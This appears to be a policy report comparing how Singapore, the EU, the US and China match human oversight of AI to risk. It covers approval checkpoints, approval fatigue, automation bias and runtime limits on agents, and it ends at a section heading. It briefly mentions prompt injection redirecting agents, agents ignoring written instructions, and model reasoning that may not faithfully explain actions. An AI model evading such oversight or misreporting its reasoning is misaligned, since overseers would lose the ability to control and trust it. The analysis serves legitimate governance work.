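# Human oversight of AI scaled to risk or required uniformly: Singapore, the EU, the United States and China compared

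## What does it mean to scale human oversight to risk?

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system while it works, judge its output and step in when something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes stepping in as overriding, suspending or disregarding the system's output in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). A government that wants such oversight must decide how much to require. For example, it could require a person to approve the output of both a hospital's AI diagnostic tool and a shop's AI product recommender, or only that of the diagnostic tool.

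Singapore, the European Union, the United States and China all vary the demand with the risk, though they do so in quite different ways.

### Risk, tiers and two kinds of rule

Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its web page of definitions from the EU AI Act (2024), uses the term this way. So does *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. Neither text gives a formula for combining probability and severity. An assessor who multiplies them will give the same score to a tool that delays every user by one minute and a tool that delays one user in a thousand by a thousand minutes, though many people would rather guard against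 the rare long delay.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) separates severity from probability in its 2020 framework for companies, which puts them on the two axes of a grid. The framework also suggests other factors that may matter, such as whether anyone can reverse the harm and whether a human could usefully take part in the decision at all. Some harms are hard to place on any scale. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that the word "risk" implies numbers, yet the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgment. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about how risky the same hiring tool is without either having made a mistake.

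A risk tier is a class of systems, uses, actions or models that carries its own duties. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes four tiers in the EU law. The law bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, such as tools that grade exams or sort job applications, may go on the market if they meet a full set of requirements, including human oversight. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots have transparency duties, and everything else is minimal-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, gives spam filters and computer games as examples of applications that face few rules or none. Tiers make a rule usable, but they divide a continuous quantity into a few categories, so two systems with nearly equal risk can face very different duties if a boundary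 runs between them.

Proportionate oversight requires more human involvement as the estimated risk of the system or action rises. The EDPS recommends this approach, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones where it is low. A uniform mandate requires the same human involvement for everything in its scope, whatever the estimated risk of the individual case.

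Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is a well-known uniform rule that predates the AI Act. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that legal writers widely read the article as requiring a human in the decision chain. On that reading, and leaving aside the article's exceptions, a lender needs a person in the chain whether its software wrongly refuses one applicant in ten or one in ten thousand.

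### In, over and out of the loop

Rules about human involvement usually draw on three basic arrangements, and the PDPC illustrates each with an everyday case.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. A doctor may use AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition, but makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. With a human over the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a satellite navigation system plans the route, but the driver can change it during the trip to avoid congestion. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without live supervision, though someone may audit its actions later. An online shop may recommend products this way, based on a customer's profile.

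Baum and Laux distinguish the first two by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch", who can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. By this test, a system that waits for approval differs in kind from one that gives its supervisor a short time to veto, even if the two screens look alike. A distracted supervisor delays the decision in the first system but lets an error through in the second.

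The test also applies to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs human confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless a human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A law that required "a human in the loop" for cars would not specify which of these decisions it covered.

Writers disagree on the labels. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "on the loop" for people who monitor a system and handle exceptions, and "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. People in the second role can easily supervise many systems, but they learn of harm to an individual late.

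Researchers have tried to match oversight arrangements to levels of risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes that at the highest risk, humans should keep primary authority and use AI only as an adviser. At medium to medium-high risk, a person should approve each output, and at low to medium risk, the system may act under continuous supervision. This proportionate scheme assumes that placing a person closer to the decision will prevent more harm, which is not a safe assumption. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes, partly because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

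### Where regimes differ

Two governments can both describe their approach as risk-based and still demand very different things, depending largely on whether they sort uses, sectors, single actions or models into tiers. The EU mostly sorts uses, but it also places additional duties on general-purpose models whose training used a large amount of computation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Part of China's policy on agents sorts decisions by who may make them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, only the user may make some decisions, the agent needs the user's authorisation for others, and the agent may make others by itself.

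The choice of unit matters because risk can vary widely within one unit. An office agent might read a calendar and then send a payment. A single risk tier for the whole agent would treat both steps alike, but assigning a tier to each action would allow them to be treated differently. Some companies already sort by action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk operations.

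Regimes also differ in who assigns the tier. Legislators may write a list, or a regulator may decide. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it, may also decide. When either one classifies its own system, this is called self-classification. It leaves the decision to the people who know the system best, but they also have the most to gain from a lower tier.

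Human oversight can mean approving every decision, watching a screen with the power to stop the system, or hearing appeals afterwards. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is demanding because it requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. The same concern affects how systems are sorted into risk tiers. If a company could lower its system's tier by having an employee nominally review the output, that nominal review would remove the duty of oversight. The European Commission's draft guidelines do not allow a lower tier on this basis when the employee cannot in fact overturn the output. US federal policy likewise allows officials to place a use of AI in the stricter class whether or not a human oversees the decision.

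Finally, not all of the rules are binding. The PDPC invites organisations to adopt whichever elements of its framework are relevant to them. The AI Act is law, but some of its duties may not apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* records that EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and set August 2028 for the systems under Annex I.

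### Most regimes are hybrids

The common design among the four governments is to sort AI uses into tiers, with human oversight duties that rise from tier to tier but are the same within each tier. None of the four requires the same human involvement for all AI or grades every case individually.

The EU combines scaled and uniform oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design every high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it, a duty that does not apply to minimal-risk systems. Within the high-risk tier, oversight measures must also scale, being "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is subject to a uniform rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, regardless of the system's confidence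 level. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

American federal policy has a similar structure with fewer layers. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets one list of minimum practices for all high-impact AI, which covers agency uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum also calls for risk management proportionate to the anticipated risk. Because a regime can be uniform at one level and graded at another, it makes more sense to compare regimes level by level than to classify each one as a whole.

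### Two ways to be wrong

Each system's tier depends on an estimate of its risk, which can be wrong. Under-classification puts a system in a lower tier than its actual risk warrants, and over-classification puts it in a higher one.

If a welfare office treats software that decides benefit claims as ordinary office software, nobody has to check the refusals, and families may go without income for months before anyone notices a pattern. The office could also make the opposite mistake with its spam filter and have an employee approve every blocked message. It would then lose working time, and some mail would arrive late.

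The two mistakes differ in how much harm they do and in whom they affect. Under-classification harms the families, who had no say in the classification and may never learn that software was involved. The office pays for the needless checks that over-classification causes and can see the expense in its own budget, so it has good reason to correct that mistake. Nothing similar prompts it to correct under-classification until the harm surfaces, and by then the harm may be irreversible. Teichmann finds both concerns in the AI Act, which combines precaution against serious or irreparable harm with an effort to avoid undue burdens on low-risk AI. If legislators lower the threshold for the strict tier to cover more of the dangerous systems, they will also cover more harmless ones.

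Given this asymmetry, choosing the higher tier when in doubt seems reasonable. But delaying a useful medical tool can harm patients, and needless checks take time and attention from the people who must catch serious errors.

### The case for each kind of rule

The main argument for graded rules is that human attention is limited. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes what happens when designers try something close to it. Users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Perplexity and Anthropic raised the same problem in a US government consultation, where Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. These companies sell AI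 products and have an interest in fewer interruptions, but the mechanism is plausible without their testimony. It also makes graded rules a matter of safety as well as practicality, because if each trivial approval makes users more careless about the next, requiring approval for every action weakens review of the actions that matter.

Within their scope, uniform rules work without a correct estimate of risk, which matters a lot while estimates are poor. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major framework has yet specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms, or how anyone could verify that a system meets such a threshold. If an assessor wrongly rates a person's case as low-risk, a uniform rule still gives that person the human check that a graded rule would leave out. Uniform rules are also easier to inspect, because inspectors can check whether someone reviewed a decision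 without first reassessing how risky it was.

Uniform rules still require some classification, because someone must decide which cases they cover. Under Article 22, for instance, someone must decide which effects on a person are significant. But drawing one boundary leaves fewer chances for error than drawing several. Which kind of rule protects people better in a given field depends largely on how well anyone can estimate the risk in advance and how quickly reviewers tire.

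### Four governments, four designs

Singapore publishes guidance and lets each organisation weigh its own risks and choose how closely people should supervise. The European Union writes its risk tiers into law and requires providers to build the means of oversight into every high-risk system. US federal policy binds government agencies and lets their officials determine which uses are high-impact. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports on guidelines that three Chinese government bodies issued jointly in May 2026. Under these, China plans to have regulators control how AI agents operate in sensitive sectors and to leave everyday uses largely to self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

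## How does Singapore match human involvement to risk?

Singapore's guidance on how closely people should supervise AI includes two general frameworks, one from 2020 on AI-assisted decisions and one from 2026 on AI agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, also issued its own guidelines on AI risk for financial firms in October 2026.

### The 2020 grid

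The second edition of the PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) includes a grid that classes the severity and probability of harm as high or low. The four cells guide the choice of whether to keep a human in, over or out of the loop.

Two of the cells are easy to decide. If harm is unlikely and would be minor, the human can stay out of the loop. If severe harm is likely, a person should approve each decision.

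The right level of human involvement is less obvious in the other two cells. When a failure would be severe but very rare, an approver will spend nearly all day confirming correct outputs and may well miss the failure when it comes. A supervisor with a good alarm might do better. When errors are frequent but small, correcting them in batches may be enough. The framework's other factors, such as reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement, help in these cases. For example, nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading, however severe the possible losses.

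The grid works best for a system that makes one kind of decision over and over. An AI agent may take dozens of different actions during one task, and those actions may belong in different cells.

### What makes an agent risky

IMDA's agentic framework extends the 2020 framework to AI agents. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It keeps the grid's two dimensions under the names "impact" and "likelihood", and lists features of an agent that raise each one.

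Impact depends first on how much error the work can tolerate. An agent that executes financial transactions can do more damage than one that summarises internal meetings. Access to sensitive data raises the impact too, especially if the agent can store the data between sessions. So does the power to change records rather than just read them, or to control a whole computer rather than a few fixed tools. Impact is also higher when an action is hard to undo. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to a client.

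Likelihood rises when the agent plans its own workflow instead of following a set procedure, and when the task has many steps or calls for more analysis. Version 1.5 added the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents from outside vendors as factors. Several agents that hand work to one another may fail in ways that testing each agent alone would not reveal, and an organisation may not know much about how a vendor's agents work or have much control over them.

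Access to external systems appears on both lists. An agent that sends data to other companies' services can leak the data or overload those services, which raises the impact of a failure. An agent that reads the open web may come across text that an attacker planted to redirect it (a prompt injection), which makes a failure more likely.

IMDA's approach is somewhat circular, because it treats autonomy as a cause of risk and says that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how much humans are involved. In practice, an organisation therefore has to propose a level of human involvement before it can assess the risk, then change the design and reassess it if the risk is too high. IMDA describes its framework as iterative, and tells organisations to decide at the end whether they can tolerate the remaining risk.

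Human approval is also only one way to lower the risk. A company worried about a coding agent deleting its files could have an engineer approve every command, or it could remove the agent's permission to delete. Removing the permission requires nobody's attention and works equally well at any hour. IMDA generally prefers such limits, which the software enforces, to written instructions that the agent might ignore. Where an organisation can't set reliable limits, IMDA advises it to add monitoring or human review.

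### Four levels of human involvement

In place of the three loop arrangements, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement for agents, which it adapts from work by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- **Agent proposes, human operates:** a person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate:** the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it makes a payment or writes to a database. The person can also pause the agent or take over its work at any time.
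- **Agent operates, human approves:** the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes:** the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The first level is clearly human-in-the-loop. The last sounds like human-over-the-loop, but its description mentions only a later audit, so an organisation could adopt it with nobody watching live, which would put the human out of the loop. The two middle levels keep a person in the loop at some steps and less closely involved in the rest. They differ mainly in how many steps require approval, so an organisation that picks one still has to decide where the agent must stop for approval.

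IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint. The first covers high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter. The second covers irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or sending a payment. The third depends on how the agent is behaving. For example, a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median should stop and ask, even though picking a route is normally harmless. Users can set the fourth kind themselves, such as by requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

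The checkpoint for unusual behaviour partly makes up for errors in the risk assessment, because it can catch an action that nobody thought to list. The other kinds of checkpoint work only if someone foresaw that the action would matter. However, this checkpoint needs software that can recognise unusual behaviour, and a mistake that an agent repeats every day will soon look normal.

Checkpoints can also require different amounts of human effort. For simple database access, a person may just approve or reject the request. For a complicated plan, it may be better to let them edit it before approving it, and for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written justification. If the supervisor is unreachable, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. The agent then can't proceed just because nobody stopped it, which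 in Baum and Laux's terms keeps the person a gate rather than a switch. IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether reviewers really check what they approve.

None of this specifies how much human involvement a given level of risk requires, so two companies with the same agent could follow the framework carefully and choose different levels of involvement.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

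Of the framework's company case studies, the one from Dayos shows most clearly how to use a risk assessment to divide work between AI and people. Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an AI agent that reads every internal request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The changeover took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

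Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review the work at each step. It then used the scores to place each type of ticket in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it if the user objects, and closes the ticket | The user confirms or pushes back; a reviewer audits a sample of tickets biweekly |
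| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to integration mappings, failed connections between systems | Checks logs and connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes up a proposed fix | A qualified engineer reviews the fix and must approve it before anything runs |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Takes no action | People do the work themselves |

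Out of every 1,000 tickets, engineers review the agent's work on 300, and staff handle another 100 without the agent. If Dayos required engineers to approve everything the agent did, they would have 600 more tickets to review, most of them routine.

The person involved in Tier 1 is the employee who raised the ticket. They can tell whether the new password works, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the company should have granted the access they asked for. They also have no reason to object if it grants too much.

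Dayos bars the agent from high-risk work, which it places in Tier 3. This is stricter than any of the four levels. The company plans to reconsider the ban for specific actions as safeguards improve.

The three questions resemble the 2020 framework's factors, but none covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake. A type of ticket that the agent often got wrong would still be placed in Tier 1 if each error were small and reversible. Dayos would have to discover the problem through its audits, which cover only a sample. The same answer to the question about human review can also lead to opposite decisions. If nobody can realistically check the agent's work, that is a reason to automate a harmless task but to keep the agent away from a dangerous one.

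Reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy confidential files before the next audit, and resetting the password again won't undo that. An access request in Tier 1 also seems hard to distinguish from a permission modification in Tier 3, since granting access usually means changing someone's permissions.

Dayos assigned each type of ticket to a tier, but the agent decides which type each new ticket is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the engineer may not review the ticket. For every Tier 1 action, the system records a confidence score and the agent's reasoning about the classification, and the reviewer can examine both. That helps, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

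The case study reports the savings but no error rates for any tier. It shows that a company can build and run a scheme like this, but not whether Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

### Other ways to divide the work

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, bases approval requirements on the type of action instead. By default, its coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts only for the session. Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for one that touches live systems or secret credentials.

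Dayos had to score each type of ticket before launch, while Tencent's defaults can apply to a task nobody has assessed. But the type of action is a poor guide to the stakes. Editing a file could mean fixing a typo or changing the code that processes payments, which is presumably why Tencent lets users adjust the settings for each project. A separate problem is whether this approach still works when an agent takes thousands of actions.

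By default, approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, which is a bit surprising because a shell command can do everything a file edit can and more. Tencent compensates with monitoring that can require new approval when a command resembles one the user already allowed but looks suspicious or riskier.

Other companies in the framework set the level of human involvement for a whole process or a whole agent. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read customers' financial documents and draft memos on where the customers' wealth came from. The agents make no decisions, and human reviewers validate their work. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps recruiters and hiring managers in charge of shortlisting and final selection. The pharmaceutical company MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through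 a quick internal review, while those at higher levels may need an architecture review and testing. MSD won't enable the highest levels until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, needs less human attention than its stakes might suggest. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a set of employee records, rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them, so nobody has to approve the individual steps. This protects well against payments that break the limits, but a wrong payment that falls within them can still go through.

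### The financial regulator's guidelines

Both general frameworks are voluntary, and IMDA mostly describes what organisations "should consider". Financial firms face firmer expectations.

MAS opened a consultation on AI risk guidelines in November 2025. Under the draft, each firm would assess the materiality of its AI, meaning how much a given use matters for risk. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists three dimensions for that assessment: impact, complexity and reliance. These are roughly how much harm the AI could do, how complicated it is and how heavily the firm depends on it. Firms would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to materiality.

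Reliance has no direct counterpart in the 2020 grid. Suppose two banks use the same credit model. One lets it decide on loans, while the other gives its score to a loan officer along with other evidence. The model is equally complex at both banks, but the first bank relies on it much more and would have reason to give it a higher risk rating. The second bank's lower rating would make sense only if the officer actually weighs the other evidence.

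The draft also set baseline policies for all firms and added expectations for those that had integrated AI into their business operations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and they keep the graded approach. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists proportionality to risk among the key expectations and notes that firms may tailor their approach to their own risk profiles. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that respondents to the consultation, firms that will do much of the tailoring themselves, expressed "strong support" for proportionality.

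The guidelines also call for effective oversight by the board and senior management, which is different from human oversight of an AI system's output. Directors set the firm's appetite for AI risk and decide who is accountable for it, but they don't check individual loan decisions. Firms are responsible for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

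Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines and until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, according to Tan. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline of the policy, describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering life cycle controls and capability. The consultation draft placed human oversight among the life cycle controls, so that expectation will probably apply from 2028. A bank would then have a year between setting up its system for rating AI risk and having to show that its human oversight matches the ratings.

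A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for that alone, unlike a firm that breaches a binding MAS notice. But MAS supervises these firms continuously and can take poor observance into account when it assesses how risky a firm is. This gives a bank that needs its regulator's confidence a strong reason to follow the guidelines, while a retailer reading IMDA's framework has no comparable supervisor.

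### Agents in finance

The MAS guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS has also been working on them separately. In March 2026, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms completed a toolkit with MAS for managing AI risk. The toolkit also covers agentic AI, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

A more specific proposal followed in July, when MAS and industry partners published a white paper titled "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime". They developed it under BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme that supports responsible AI in the financial sector (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). They start from the premise that agents increasingly act on their own and too fast for practical human oversight. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework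 for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the proposed remedy as "governance checkpoints", which verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. These are meant to keep the agent within a mandate and risk limits the firm has set in advance. Firms have tested the approach in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice.

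The white paper uses "checkpoint" differently from IMDA, whose checkpoints are places where the agent stops for a person. The white paper addresses agents that work faster than people, so software presumably does most of the checking, much as the hardware does in Terminal 3's payroll system. People then exercise judgment mainly in setting the mandate and the limits. This may be the only workable arrangement for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a minute, but a badly chosen limit would affect all of those payments before anyone noticed.

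The white paper is an industry framework, not a set of supervisory expectations, so for now a bank that wants to let an agent move customers' money must decide for itself which payments a person should approve. According to Tan, MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what additional guidance for agents would be useful. On 18 November, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and the chairman of MAS, announced safe agentic transactions as one of three national AI missions for financial services (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

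## How does the EU match human involvement to risk?

The EU's AI Act lists the systems that need human oversight, whereas Singapore lets each organisation decide how closely people should supervise its AI. The Act also sets out what overseers must be able to do, but it leaves the amount of oversight largely to the companies that build and use the systems. None of the Act's oversight duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

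### Only one tier requires human oversight

The AI Act's strictest tier consists of banned practices. These include manipulation that causes significant harm, indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the full list.

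Adding a human reviewer generally doesn't make a banned practice lawful, but the scope of one ban does depend on human involvement. The Act prohibits AI that relies solely on a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. It allows AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime.

High-risk systems form the next tier, and a system can enter it in two ways. The first is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives examples of safety components. AI that monitors a train's speed to prevent collisions would count. AI that times a lift's doors might also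 count, even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat would not, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Systems with these uses are exempt if they pose no significant risk.

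The tier below high-risk carries only transparency duties. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial, but nobody has to check the images. The Act imposes almost no duties on providers and deployers of all remaining systems. They must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, as those in the other tiers must, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. General-purpose models have separate rules.

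A company can't leave the high-risk tier by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. This avoids the circularity in IMDA's framework, where human involvement affects the risk rating that is supposed to determine it, but it also means that the classification doesn't reflect how good a company's reviewers are.

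### Article 14, step by step

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty doesn't require a person to approve each output. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer could be either a "gate" or a "switch".

Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add controls where appropriate for risks they can't eliminate. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on a reviewer to catch an error that it could have prevented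 through design.

The amount of oversight must then match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of an exam-grading tool could program it to withhold any low-confidence grade until a teacher confirms it. The maker could also instruct schools to have teachers re-mark a sample of papers. In either case, the provider chooses the measures, though it may know little about the schools that will buy the tool.

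Finally, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

The requirement of a safe state matters because stopping can be dangerous. For example, a button that cut the power to a moving machine might make the machine more dangerous.

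Making a system's output interpretable may be harder than providing a working stop button. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports researcher Cornelia Kutterer's warning that training overseers will be of limited help if nobody can understand how a system reaches its decisions. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 out of 100 with no explanation can override it but has little basis for deciding whether to.

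The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. A person who knows about this tendency can still accept a wrong answer, for example when tired. Nothing in Article 14 requires the provider to show that overseers actually catch errors.

### The deployer's part

Only the deployer can supply a person to use the override button that a provider can build into a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

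Each of these conditions rules out a different kind of nominal overseer. A new employee who has never seen the system fail may lack competence or training. A junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from the system's recommendation lacks authority. The article doesn't mention time, but support presumably includes enough of it, since even a well-qualified reviewer with ten seconds per case can do little more than click "approve".

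Companies may underestimate this duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, guidance from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person understands the system or has ever overruled it.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties cover problems that no single reviewer would notice, such as a slow rise in refusals for one group of applicants.

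### A common floor, with more oversight above it

The EU sets the same minimum for all high-risk systems and requires more oversight as the risk grows. Every provider must supply the means to understand, question, override and stop the system, and every deployer must assign someone who can use them. How many outputs that person checks, and whether the system waits for their approval, depends on the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

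Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in certain products, including aircraft and, since the July amendments, machinery. Sector laws are meant to impose equivalent requirements instead. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for other regulated products, such as medical devices, if the laws governing those products protect people at least as well.

The Act doesn't explain how to decide what oversight is commensurate. Apart from the two-person rule, it sets no minimum for the share of outputs reviewed, the time spent on each review or the share of errors an overseer must catch. It also doesn't rank the three factors, which can conflict. For example, a system that controls a building's heating pumps may act alone all day, but more is at stake with a tool that only advises a judge, because it affects a person's liberty. The pump system would need closer supervision if autonomy mattered most,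 and the judge's tool would if risk did.

It is also unclear whether the provider should measure the risk before or after accounting for its other safeguards. A provider that halves a system's error rate might argue that half as much human review is now commensurate. That could be reasonable, but the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot, and reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking.

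Two providers could therefore read Article 14 carefully and reach different conclusions about how much oversight it requires, as two companies could under Singapore's framework. But an EU provider must include an assessment of its oversight measures in the technical documentation, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an explainer from VDE, a German engineering association. An authority can then examine that assessment and disagree with it.

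The Commission plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 address only which systems are high-risk.

### What the standards add

Technical standards are supposed to make Article 14 more concrete. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

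The standard on human oversight was originally part of EN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to the Serbian standards institute's page on an earlier draft (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*). The European standards committee's catalogue entry for the current draft describes Part 1 as covering only logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Human oversight now has its own Part 3. The German standards body published an English version on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Neither part was a harmonised standard at the draft stage, so following a draft gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

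The draft of Part 3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Under DIN's outline, the provider also identifies risk scenarios, considers how quickly someone would have to react, and selects and documents its measures. For example, if harm would follow within half a second, a person monitoring continuously could not react in time, so the provider would need an automatic safeguard. The draft has a separate clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

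Other clauses address overload, testing for automation bias, and limits on the risk that may remain when the deployer carries out the measures. The testing clause could be important because Article 14 requires only awareness of the bias. But unless the final standard links levels of risk to particular measures, a provider could follow every step and still choose lighter oversight than a more cautious competitor would.

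### Who must do what for a CV-screening tool

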